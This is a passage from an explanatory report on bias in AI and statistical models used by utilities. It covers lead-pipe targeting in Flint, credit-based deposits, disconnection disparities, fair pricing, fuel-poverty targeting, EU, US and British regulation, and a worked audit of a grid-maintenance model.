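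The two periods are not directly comparable. According to the original paper, the actual hit rate was 81.2% up to September 2017, but the model had "less impact on the choice of replacement homes" than on inspections, for political and logistical reasons. The officials who chose where to dig therefore deserve some of the credit for the early success. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey that misprints the year as 2007, cites 6,228 replacements at 8,833 homes for 2017 as a whole, a rate of about 70%. It calls this rate "accuracy", but a hit rate doesn't count lead pipes at homes where nobody dug.

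The city's obligations also affect the comparison. A 2017 court settlement required it to dig at 18,000 homes, and a later change extended the requirement to all eligible homes, an estimated 28,400. Once a city has to dig everywhere, a model can change the order of the work but not the final hit rate. If early targeting succeeds, the rate falls later because fewer lead pipes remain.

That does not explain the low rate in 2018, because crews had not yet dug at many of the homes likely to have lead. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) lists the precincts where crews dug most that year and those where the model had predicted the most lead. The totals below are calculated from the paper's rounded rates.

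| Precincts | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the most digs | 1,565 | 19% | 8% |
| Five with the highest predictions | 74 | 85% | 98% |

This is better evidence than the contrast between 80% and 15%, because it compares places in the same year under the same firm. The developers made the comparison, and crews may not have chosen typical homes within each precinct, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Ignoring the predictions almost certainly delayed the removal of lead pipes. It remains unclear how much of the overall difference in hit rates was due to the model.

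The financial loss is also less certain than it looks. Webb and colleagues put the cost of a replacement at $5,000 and of an unnecessary dig at $3,000, so with a hit rate of r, each lead line removed costs

$5,000 + $3,000 × (1/r − 1).

That is $5,750 at 80% and $22,000 at 15%. Water Online (2019) reported that Flint spent $19.4 million reburying copper pipes, but under the final terms of the settlement, the city would have had to dig at most of those homes anyway. The more lasting harm was to households that kept drinking water from lead pipes while crews dug up copper ones.

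The city later wanted to skip almost all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods because it believed they were too new to have lead. The model predicted hazardous pipes at 48 of them. Crews had already checked eight homes there and found such pipes at three. Elsewhere, they had found them at only two of 100 homes listed as built since 2000. In 2020 the court ordered the city to include the two neighbourhoods because its records for them were incomplete and partly based on assumptions.

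### Reserving inspections for random and uncertain cases

A utility that inspects only the customers with the highest scores cannot discover which low scores are wrong. It can find out by spending part of its inspection budget on customers chosen at random. Suppose it makes 10,000 theft inspections a year, 72% of them find theft, and 4% of all customers steal. If it chooses customers at random for 500 of those inspections, it can expect to catch 340 fewer thieves, a loss of about 5%.

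In return, the utility can estimate the overall theft rate to within about 1.7 percentage points and test the model on customers it would not have flagged. The sample is too small to compare districts, since 50 inspections in each of ten districts would find only about two thieves per district. The utility could combine several years of results or sample more heavily in areas it has rarely inspected. It would then have to record each customer's chance of selection, so that a customer with a 1-in-100 chance counts five times as much in the estimate as one with a 1-in-20 chance.

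Inspecting uncertain cases sacrifices fewer detections than random inspection and often improves the model faster, but it gives little information about customers the model wrongly classifies as safe. Random inspections provide that information but require visiting about 480 honest customers. Routine meter checks could reduce this burden. The Spanish utility's data already separate visits prompted by suspicion from other visits. Routine visits are not a random sample, but the inspectors did not choose those customers because they suspected theft.

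## How can biased models affect utility customers' prices, debts and support?

A theft model mainly affects the customers it flags, but utilities make other decisions about nearly everyone who opens an account. They decide who pays a deposit, whose supply to cut off over an unpaid bill, what to charge, and whom to help. A model can guide each of these decisions, and its two kinds of error cause different harms.

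| Decision | Label | Likely proxy | Harm if the model wrongly flags a household | Harm if the model misses a household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit or debt collection | Bill long overdue | Credit history, address | It pays a needless deposit or faces debt collectors | Its unpaid debt may raise other customers' bills |
| Disconnection | Past disconnection | Neighbourhood | It loses power although it would have paid | Its debt keeps growing |
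| Higher price | Electricity use | Age, household type | It pays too much | It pays too little, and others make up the difference |
| Offer of payment for flexibility | Response to earlier offers | Income, battery ownership | It gets an offer it cannot use | It loses a chance to earn money |
| Help with bills or heating | Fuel poverty | Online activity, area | It uses up money meant for others | It goes without help |

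### Deposits and refused contracts

Utilities already use scores to decide who must pay a deposit. Under its *Security Deposits And Credit Policy*, the Pennsylvania utility PPL Electric can ask for one if an applicant's score is too low. The deposit is one-sixth of the estimated annual bill, and PPL keeps it until the customer has made 12 payments in a row on time and in full. A household expecting to pay $1,800 a year would have to pay a $300 deposit before moving in.

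The credit agency Equifax sells utilities a score that uses traditional credit records to predict which new customers will fail to pay. Equifax's *Enhanced Risk Scoring for Utility Companies* defines failure as falling at least 61 days behind, or having the debt written off, within nine months of opening an account. Suppose 20% of applicants with low scores would meet this definition. If a utility charged 1,000 of them a deposit, 800 would pay it even though they would not have fallen that far behind or had a debt written off.

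In its policy statement *Consumer Protections, Service Quality, and Reliability*, AARP, an American organisation for older people, objects that such deposits fall more heavily on communities of colour and people with low incomes. AARP adds that people tend to pay utility bills before other debts, so a missed credit-card payment reveals little about whether they will pay for electricity. Training a model on utility payments would partly address this, because the model would give little weight to credit records that did not predict those payments. But even with accurate scores, a utility could demand the most deposits from the people least able to afford them.

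The label can also misrepresent who will eventually pay. Most US states protect some elderly and disabled people, and households with young children, from disconnection in months when bills are high. The National Consumer Law Center's *Full File Utility Credit Reporting* (2026) notes that these customers sometimes defer part of a bill because they know they are protected. Suppose 5% of all households never pay, and another 10% of protected households defer a winter bill and pay it in spring. If the utility records deferred bills as overdue, a model will learn a risk of 15% for protected households and 5% for the rest, although both groups are equally likely to pay in the end.

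Some places restrict how utilities can use scores. Pennsylvania Code's *Procedures for Applicants* requires utilities to base deposits on the individual's credit risk, not on the credit reputation of the area. According to the DC Public Service Commission's *Consumer Bill of Rights*, utilities in Washington, DC, cannot demand a deposit from first-time customers, which removes the main use for a score like Equifax's.

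In Austria, where customers can choose their energy supplier, a supplier can refuse them because of a poor credit score. In October 2023, a man applied to the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft through an agent. He received a welcome email and, within a minute, a rejection because of his credit rating. The supplier had automatically requested a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870. By the customer's account, the score was 403, and the supplier appears to have rejected everyone at 400 or above. When he complained, KSV1870 checked the score by hand and lowered it. The supplier offered him different terms in January 2024, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

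Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled that KSV1870's automated scoring was unlawful but an energy supplier's automated refusal of a customer was lawful. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that checking each for half an hour would take about 18 full-time staff. It also found that both companies had failed to explain the decision properly. noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the customer, said the ruling was not final. The case shows how a score can determine access to energy, but the authority did not compare error rates between groups.

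CRIF, another Austrian agency, gives people scores from 250 to 700, with higher scores being better. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analysed 28,000 scores of about 2,440 people who had requested their records. It lists the energy companies Verbund, Energie AG and MaxEnergy as apparently regular users of CRIF. Women averaged 547 and men 522. People in Vienna averaged 523, and people outside Austria's three largest cities averaged 530. Scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age, which would put a 60-year-old about 78 points above a 30-year-old.

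noyb's *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now* says that CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of the people in its database and scores them on age, sex and address alone. If so, the agency is judging most people by how it expects others like them to behave. However, noyb is suing CRIF, its participants volunteered, and the averages do not show whether the scores predict payment. CRIF says that its scores do not decide whether companies accept a customer. In an earlier case that noyb took up, though, an electricity supplier gave a low CRIF score as its only reason for refusing someone.

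CRIF may have to change its methods in any case. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports a ruling by Austria's highest civil court that credit agencies may not collect data from address brokers that hold it for marketing.

### Disconnection

The best data on unequal disconnections come from Xcel Energy, the largest electric utility in Minnesota. In *Racial and Economic Disparities in Electric Reliability and Service Quality*, Pradhan and Chan (2024) combined Xcel's records for 2017 to 2022 with census data on neighbourhoods of about 1,250 people. From 2017 to 2019, Xcel disconnected 33 of every 1,000 households a year for non-payment in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the highest share of people of colour, compared with about 10 of every 1,000 in the rest.

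Income explains only part of this difference. Pradhan and Chan fitted a regression that accounted for median income, poverty, unemployment, population density, renting, the age of homes, and differences between counties and periods. The table shows the changes associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of residents who are people of colour.

| Outcome per 1,000 households | Average | Change, adjusting only for county and period | Change with all controls |
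|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected for non-payment | 6.8 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Had an outage of more than 12 hours | 23.0 | +0.7 (not significant) | +2.1 |

The disconnection gap is large relative to the average and appeared in every period. The outage result is weaker because it depends on the control variables, and in 2017–2019 neighbourhoods with the most people of colour had no more outages of this length than others. The study found no consistent racial gap in frequent outages, so it adds to the mixed evidence on reliability described earlier.

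Pradhan and Chan do not claim that race caused the differences or that Xcel's planners discriminated. Their figures describe neighbourhoods, so two areas with the same median income could still differ in savings or in how far behind residents were on their bills. Their study gives an example of the unequal records an AI system might learn from, but they did not examine such a system.

Disconnection is a poor label for predicting who won't pay because, like "hired", it records an organisation's decision. Suppose 100 households in each of two districts are three months behind, and the utility disconnects 30 in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on disconnections will score households in the first district three times as high, and disconnecting the highest-scoring households first would create a feedback loop. The utility could instead use the scores to decide whom to offer a payment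 plan first.

Policy changes also distort the label. Minnesota suspended disconnections from early 2020 to August 2021, and Xcel's average disconnection rate fell from 11.9 per 1,000 households in 2017–2019 to 4.1 in 2018–2020. A model trained on the later figures would predict few disconnections even if customers were finding it harder to pay.

The television station KSDK reports that Missouri utilities are free to choose which overdue customers to start disconnecting. A utility could use a model to make that choice, but this freedom is not evidence that any Missouri utility does.

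### Prices based on predicted consumption

Utilities could also set each household's price from a forecast of its consumption. *Priority-Based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, 2021) simulates this with smart-meter data from about 5,000 Irish homes and small businesses. A model predicted each customer's next-day consumption from past use, weather, the calendar and socioeconomic details. Lohia then sorted customers into price bands by how far their forecast was from the average, and counted the lowest 40% as the favourable outcome.

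He looked for unfair bands by changing only a customer's recorded sex or age group and running the model again. If a woman is in band 5 but would be in band 3 if recorded as male, her "unfairness quotient" is 2. The method works through the disadvantaged group from the largest quotient to the smallest, giving each customer the band they would have had in the other group. It stops when the disparate impact ratio reaches 0.9. Suppose 40% of men but 30% of 1,000 women are in the cheap bands, a ratio of 0.75. The method has to move 60 women into those bands to raise the women's share to 36% and the ratio to 0.9.

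Starting with the largest quotients required fewer changes than correcting customers in random order. Lohia gives exact totals only for a separate test on criminal sentencing data, where his method changed 784 outcomes and random order changed 1,163. Stopping the corrections early keeps the forecasts closer to the originals, but it can leave some customers in a band they were given because of their age or sex.

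This check, like the paired test that the hospital model would have passed, can miss bias that does not depend on the recorded characteristic. If older people use more electricity because they are at home all day, their past consumption will put them in a higher band whatever age is recorded. The method is a proposal tested on old data, and no Irish customer paid these prices.

### Payments for flexibility

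A virtual power plant is a group of homes that a company pays to supply electricity from batteries, or to use less, when the grid needs it. Virtual power plants already operate on a large scale. The Californian utility PG&E requires at least 60% of participants in one of its programmes to come from disadvantaged or low-income communities. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the company also has to set its payments fairly.

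They compared three rules. Energy fairness asks every household for the same share of what it could supply, price fairness pays everyone the same per unit, and utility fairness gives everyone the same net benefit. If household i supplies D_i units at a price p_i, its net benefit is

U_i = p_i D_i − C_i(D_i),

where C_i is the cost to the household, including discomfort such as a colder home.

Suppose two households can supply up to 3 and 4 units of energy, and the company needs 3 in total. With one set of values from the study, supplying D units costs the less flexible household ½D² + 2D and the more flexible one ½D² + D. Each household supplies energy until one more unit would cost it as much as p, the price the company pays per unit. The less flexible household therefore supplies p − 2 units and the more flexible one supplies p − 1, and each gains ½D². The table lists the less flexible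 household first.

| Rule | Price per unit | Units supplied | Net benefit | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 3.25 and 2.75 | 1.25 and 1.75 | 0.78 and 1.53 | 8.88 |
| Energy fairness | 3.29 and 2.71 | 1.29 and 1.71 | 0.83 and 1.47 | 8.88 |
| Price fairness | 3.00 and 3.00 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 0.50 and 2.00 | 9.00 |
| Utility fairness | 3.50 and 2.50 | 1.50 and 1.50 | 1.13 and 1.13 | 9.00 |

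Equal prices make the less flexible household worse off. A company that cares only about profit pays that household more per unit because it is harder to persuade, and equal prices remove this premium. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their two-household model, price fairness never helps the less flexible household and utility fairness never harms it. They also prove that a company can satisfy all three rules at once only by buying no energy and making no profit.

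They then applied the rules to data from a field experiment in Norway, where households with higher incomes were more flexible. Full energy fairness raised customers' total net benefit by 12% and reduced the company's profit by 0.7%. Full price fairness raised the benefit by 29% and reduced profit by 2.3%, and full utility fairness raised the benefit by 50% and reduced profit by 6.5%. These totals do not show how much poorer households gained, and the result for two households suggests that they could be left with less under equal prices.

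The study assumes that the company knows exactly how each household will respond, so the inequality it finds comes from real differences in flexibility, not from biased predictions. A real company may have to predict responses using data from past participants, which brings back the problem of selective labels. If few poor households have taken part, a model may underestimate their response and lead the company to make them fewer offers.

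A lack of grid capacity does not seem to be what keeps households in poorer parts of Minnesota from getting solar panels or batteries. Pradhan and Chan found that the grid had room for about 2.5 kW of new solar panels or batteries per household in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, compared with 1.7 kW elsewhere, perhaps because fewer residents had installed any.

### Finding customers who need help

The strongest argument for using AI on customer data is that utilities and governments often fail to find the people their support is meant for. Many programmes target areas rather than individual homes. In a hypothetical city of ten districts with 1,000 homes each, suppose 300 homes in each of the two poorest districts cannot afford adequate heating, and 75 in each of the other eight cannot. Offering help only in the two poorest districts would miss half of the 1,200 homes in need, and 70% of the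 homes offered help would not need it.

Companies that sell analytics say that smart-meter data can solve this. In Utility Analytics Institute's *AMI Data + AI*, the product chief at Bidgely, one such company, argues that a model could detect when a household drastically cuts its heating in a cold spell and offer help weeks before it misses a payment. He gives no results. The same drop in consumption can look like theft, so the household's treatment may depend on which model processes its data first. *uZero*, a report by the developer UrbanTide, describes combining smart-meter data from across Great Britain with other sources to identify areas for support.

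BEIS's *Machine learning and fuel poverty targeting* (2017), a pilot by the British energy ministry of the time, trained a model on English homes whose fuel poverty status was known from a national survey. Among 2,692 test homes, the model flagged 266 of the 296 in fuel poverty, but also 865 that were not. About one in four flagged homes was in fuel poverty, compared with one in nine of all the test homes.

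*Machine Learning with Administrative Data for Energy Poverty Identification in the UK* (2025), a University College London study, got better results with 2021 survey data on 10,527 homes.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Government pilot, 2017 | 90% | 24% |
| University College London, census-type information only | 90% | 24% |
| The same, plus income, floor area and house or flat | 91% | 51% |

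If a programme visited 1,000 homes flagged by the best model, about 510 would be in fuel poverty instead of 240. This is good evidence that household data can improve targeting, but the gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers' definition of fuel poverty depends partly on income. The survey recorded income directly, but a government might have to buy estimates. Neither study used half-hourly smart-meter readings, so neither tested the vendors' main claim. Both studies compared predictions with a survey and did not track whether anyone got help.

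The Committee on Fuel Poverty, which advises the government, nevertheless urged it in *CFP's recommendations better use of data to support fuel poor* to use machine learning as soon as it was reasonably accurate. The committee put targeting efficiency at only 30% in ECO, a scheme that makes energy suppliers pay for home improvements. If this means 30% of the homes helped were fuel-poor, the 2017 model's precision was no better, although it was designed to find nearly everyone in need.

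Gaps in the data can still hide the worst-off homes. ONS Data Science Campus' *Predicting the Energy Performance Certificates (EPC) of properties* estimated ratings for homes without an official energy certificate, and found that including them would lower median efficiency scores. A programme based only on certified homes would therefore underestimate need. A model can help fill this gap, and 93% of this one's predictions were accurate to within 15 points on a 100-point scale. But such models need suitable training data. When the ministry applied its English model to Scotland and Wales, the model predicted unrealistically few fuel-poor homes.

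Good overall results can also hide a group whose members the model seldom identifies. Suppose a utility has 1,300 vulnerable customers, and the model it uses to find them relies partly on how people use its website.

| Vulnerable customers | Total | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With online accounts | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Without online accounts | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |
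| All | 1,300 | 920 | 380 | 71% |

Customers without online accounts are 23% of those in need but 47% of those the model misses. To raise the model's recall for this group to 80%, the utility would have to find another 120 customers in need. It would not normally know that the group had 300 such customers, so it would have to estimate the number by telephoning or visiting a random sample of customers who don't use the website.

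Chatbots could create a similar gap among customers who ask for help themselves. Citizens Advice's *Use of AI within the energy sector call for input response* warns that AI may affect customers' access to redress, meaning their ability to complain and have a problem put right. The dialect experiments described earlier give a reason to test utility chatbots, although they did not involve any. A utility could send its chatbot the same request in different dialects, or with and without spelling mistakes, and compare how often it offers a payment plan or passes the customer to a person.

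## Who has to check utility AI for bias, and what should a check include?

The law can treat two utility AI systems differently even when they learn from equally skewed records. In the European Union, a score that decides who can open an electricity account will soon be subject to detailed requirements to check for bias, but a model that decides which power lines to repair probably will not. The United States has no federal law written for AI in utilities, so the pressure to check for bias comes from credit law and state regulators. Great Britain relies on the conditions in energy companies' licences and official advice on how to meet them.

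### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The two high-risk categories that matter most for utilities are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret both categories narrowly in some places and broadly in others. Under the draft, an infrastructure system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the network and a national government has designated the utility as a critical entity.

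| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking-water pipes | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies that affect grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Predicting gas pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working | No |
| Warning grid operators of likely outages | No |
| Credit score that determines access to electricity | Yes |
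| Setting prices only | No |

Maintenance is a borderline case. The Commission also lists as a safety function the detection of worn parts that could directly cause physical harm if not replaced. A model that looks for power lines about to fall could therefore be high-risk, while one that schedules routine work would not be. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, but to include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission wrote its draft before this change, so some of its examples may no longer apply.

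Either way, the test for infrastructure is physical danger, so a maintenance model does not become high-risk just because it unfairly leaves poor districts with the worst lines. Deman (2026) argues in a thesis on the Act that it is best understood as a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical matter, and the infrastructure category fits that description. Even when such a system is high-risk, the Act exempts its users from two duties that would help the people affected: assessing its effects on fundamental rights before use, and explaining individual decisions to them.

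The credit category is broader and covers a credit agency's score even if another company makes the decision, as in the Austrian case described earlier. According to a law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), creditworthiness in the draft includes the ability and willingness to pay for services. A model used to decide who pays a deposit would therefore probably qualify. A theft-detection model probably would not, because it does not assess creditworthiness and the Act excludes fraud detection from this category. The high-risk rules would then not protect customers whom a utility wrongly suspects of theft.

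Developers of high-risk systems have to examine their training data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They also have to address how they labelled and cleaned the data, whether they have enough suitable data, and what they assume the data measure, according to the copy of the Act's *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If that last requirement had applied to the American hospital model, its developers would have had to confront the assumption that spending measures illness. The data must also reflect the geographical setting in which the system will operate, according to the European Commission's summary in *Article 10*, so a utility could not simply assume that a model trained on one region's network suits another's.

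These duties fall mainly on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system. A utility that builds its own model is the provider, while one that buys a model is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. The data rules do not specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The July amendment extends this permission to utilities that deploy such systems and to companies with other kinds of AI, including a maintenance model that is not high-risk. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, after establishing that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment does not oblige these additional companies to check for bias, and customers do not have to tell them their ethnicity.

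The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for both utility categories because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also lets developers sell more copies of an exempt system if its design stays the same. A private utility could therefore install a credit-scoring system in 2029 without meeting these duties if another company bought the same system in 2027. Utilities retrain many of their models regularly, so the value of the exemption will depend on whether retraining counts as a design change.

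### Credit law and state regulators in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American creditors to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. It applies to utilities because supplying electricity before the customer pays is a form of credit. The official commentary on the federal regulations gives security deposits as an example of what the law covers. A utility that demanded deposits more readily from women than from men with the same records would break this law, whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

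Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that November the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact from its equal credit rules. Under the proposal, a deposit score that did not use race would not break the rules merely because it led to Black applicants being charged deposits more often. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on hiring guidelines, described earlier, was another step in this direction.

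State AI laws do not clearly fill the gap. Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It covered decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment but did not list utility service. In 2025, legislators postponed its effective date.

State utility commissions can act more directly because they approve utilities' prices and review their spending plans. In a 2023 decision on the prices of DTE Electric, which serves the Detroit area, the Michigan Public Service Commission ordered the utility to develop a "detailed regression analysis of customer demographics and reliability" for vulnerable communities, Utility Dive reports. DTE also had to provide the data so other parties could run their own analyses. ELPC, an environmental law group, welcomed the order's requirements for better data on interruptions and more detailed analysis of community vulnerability.

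Campaigners had accused DTE of "utility redlining", arguing that its schedule for strengthening the grid favoured wealthier parts of Detroit. Michigan regulators ordered DTE and another utility, Consumers Energy, to release reliability data that people can combine with the state's map of environmental injustice (Canary Media, *Michigan regulators order DTE, Consumers to increase transparency around electric service reliability*). In June 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission also asked DTE to track customers with long interruptions separately (*MPSC orders reliability improvements guided by major audit of Consumers Energy*, 2025).

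These requirements apply whether or not DTE uses AI. They can reveal that some communities get worse service, but not, by themselves, whether a model, an engineer's judgement or old equipment is responsible. An analyst's choices can change the answer, as they did for long outages in Minnesota, so people outside DTE need access to the data to test whether its conclusion depends on such a choice.

### Ofgem's guidance in Great Britain

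Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity but not water, has not written separate rules for AI. Energy companies' licences already require them to treat customers fairly, and *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (Ofgem, 2026) describes good practice for doing so with AI. The guidance is advisory, but Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its licence conditions. The company cannot use its AI as an excuse or pass responsibility for fairness to the firm that sold it the model. Equality and data protection law also apply.

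Ofgem warns that digitally excluded customers may be missing from training data, which makes unfair treatment of them harder to notice. It recommends trials to check that a system trained on such data does not reinforce bias, and other ways of reaching the people missing from the data. It also expects companies to remove biases from training data and record each dataset's versions and weaknesses.

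The second edition, from May 2026, strengthens the expectations on explanation. Companies should keep records of the basis for AI decisions and give users a way to escalate those that seem wrong, biased or opaque. They should also tell customers how they use AI, in terms customers can understand. Ofgem added a warning that suppliers could infer a household's social and economic circumstances from its energy use, and that these inferences could affect the household's prices or access to tariffs without its knowledge.

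Ofgem had discussed some of these issues with companies at an event in October 2025. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025*, participants examined two hypothetical systems, a chatbot that tries to identify vulnerable customers and a model for planning infrastructure. They raised concerns about misclassified customers, changes in the data over time, and people who do not use digital services. They also stressed the need for human oversight, audit trails and a way to switch a system off. These are the participants' views rather than Ofgem's policy, and nobody measured a real system's errors, so the findings show what practitioners worry about but not how often those problems occur.

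Industry respondents had objected that the draft of the first edition was too prescriptive. Ofgem argues that detailed rules would be very difficult to write for a technology that changes so quickly, and it prefers to judge outcomes. But the guidance does not specify a fairness measure, a sample size or an unacceptable gap, so two suppliers with identical error rates could reach opposite conclusions about whether they treat customers fairly. Ofgem planned to ask for views in summer 2026 on AI assurance, meaning ways to show that a system works as it should, which could help settle some of these details.

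### Checking a maintenance model

Suppose a utility serves 2,000 neighbourhoods of equal size, 500 of them low-income, and can overhaul the power lines in 400 neighbourhoods each year. It wants a model to rank the neighbourhoods so that crews reach the worst lines first. None of the rules above prescribes a complete check for this model, so a proposed one is set out in the table.

| Step | Who does it | What should stop deployment |
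|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Head of maintenance, with the board's approval | Nobody can say what harm the ranking should prevent |
| Label | Developers and field engineers | The records understate faults more in some areas, and the developers cannot correct this |
| Coverage | Developers, with confirmation from an independent auditor | The model will rank areas that have almost no usable records |
| Choice of measure | Senior managers, after consulting the regulator and consumer groups | They have not agreed on a measure and a limit before seeing the results |
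| Results by group | Independent auditor | The gap exceeds the limit |
| Correction | Developers, with a new test by the auditor | The gap still exceeds the limit on new data |
| Appeal | Customer service and a named engineer | Residents and crews have no way to challenge a ranking |
| Monitoring | Maintenance staff, with yearly reports to the regulator | Nobody has the budget or authority to measure the gap and suspend the model |

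**Purpose.** The utility first has to decide what "worst" means. One neighbourhood might have ten faults a year that each cut off 50 customers for two hours, a total of 1,000 customer-hours. Another might have four faults that each cut off 200 customers for three hours, a total of 2,400. A model that predicts faults would rank the first neighbourhood higher, while one that predicts customer-hours would put the second first. If the main aim is to prevent injuries from falling lines, neither measure is suitable.

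**Label.** Suppose the utility wants to find lines that urgently need repair and plans to use recorded faults as the label. Engineers can compare the fault log with data from automatic sensors. If the sensors detected 200 faults in low-income areas and 200 elsewhere, and the log contains 110 and 170 of them, it captures 55% of the faults in low-income areas and 85% elsewhere. Fifty-five recorded faults in a low-income area then represent about as many real faults as 85 elsewhere. The developers can adjust for the difference or train the model on the sensor data instead.

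A check should look for neighbourhoods with no sensors and no recent inspections. A low score there could mean that the lines are sound or that nobody has checked them. The utility should leave those neighbourhoods out of the ranking and inspect them on a fixed schedule until it has enough data to rank them.

Recall is a sensible main measure, because overlooking a dangerous line is worse than visiting a sound one. Suppose the managers decide that recall may differ by at most 10 percentage points between low-income and other neighbourhoods. That limit is a judgement, so they should publish their reasons for it. They need to set both the measure and the limit in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever ones the model passes.

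To measure recall, crews inspect 200 randomly chosen low-income neighbourhoods and 200 others, whatever their rank. They find urgent problems in 48 of the low-income neighbourhoods and 40 of the others. The model had selected 24 of the 48 (50%) and 32 of the 40 (80%). The gap is 30 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 49. Even the low end of that interval is over the limit, so the utility should not deploy the model. A check of precision alone would have missed the gap, because in both groups about three quarters of the neighbourhoods that the model selected did need urgent work.

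If the model misses a larger share of urgent cases in low-income neighbourhoods, the developers should first look for a cause, such as missing records of equipment age. If better data do not close the gap, they can lower the score that a low-income neighbourhood needs to be selected for an overhaul. Scaled up to the whole network, the inspections suggest that the model selects 60 of 120 urgent cases in low-income neighbourhoods (50%) and 240 of 300 elsewhere (80%). Suppose the utility moves 40 of its 400 overhauls to low-income neighbourhoods, and that 50% of the places it drops and 45% of the places it adds are urgent. Recall then rises to 65% in low-income neighbourhoods and falls to 73% elsewhere, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 8. The total number of urgent cases the utility reaches falls only from 300 to 298.

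The auditor then has to repeat the test on new neighbourhoods. Another sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the auditor could tell if the correction had clearly failed but could not confirm that the true gap was below 10 points. The utility should therefore introduce the model in part of its area first and combine the results of several years' inspections.

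**Appeal.** Residents cannot challenge a ranking they do not know about, so the utility should publish each neighbourhood's place on the list and the main reasons for it. A named engineer should answer requests for an inspection within a fixed time. The utility also has to track who appeals. If better-off neighbourhoods file 90 appeals, low-income ones file 10, and half of each group's appeals succeed, the better-off neighbourhoods gain 45 overhauls and the low-income ones gain 5, which could cancel much of the correction.

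**Monitoring.** Each year, crews should inspect a random sample that includes low-ranked neighbourhoods. The utility should also report long outages by type of neighbourhood, much as Michigan's regulator asked DTE to track them. The developers need to record the date of every overhaul so that repairs do not distort the retrained model's predictions. The results should be tested by group again after every retraining.

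If the gap exceeds the limit again, the utility should suspend the model, but crews will still need a list of lines to repair. The auditor should therefore test the engineers' previous method on the same randomly inspected neighbourhoods. If that method finds only 40% of the urgent cases in low-income neighbourhoods, going back to it would leave more dangerous lines there than keeping a model that finds 50%. In that case the utility should use whichever method does less harm while it works on a better one, and tell the regulator that neither meets the limit.
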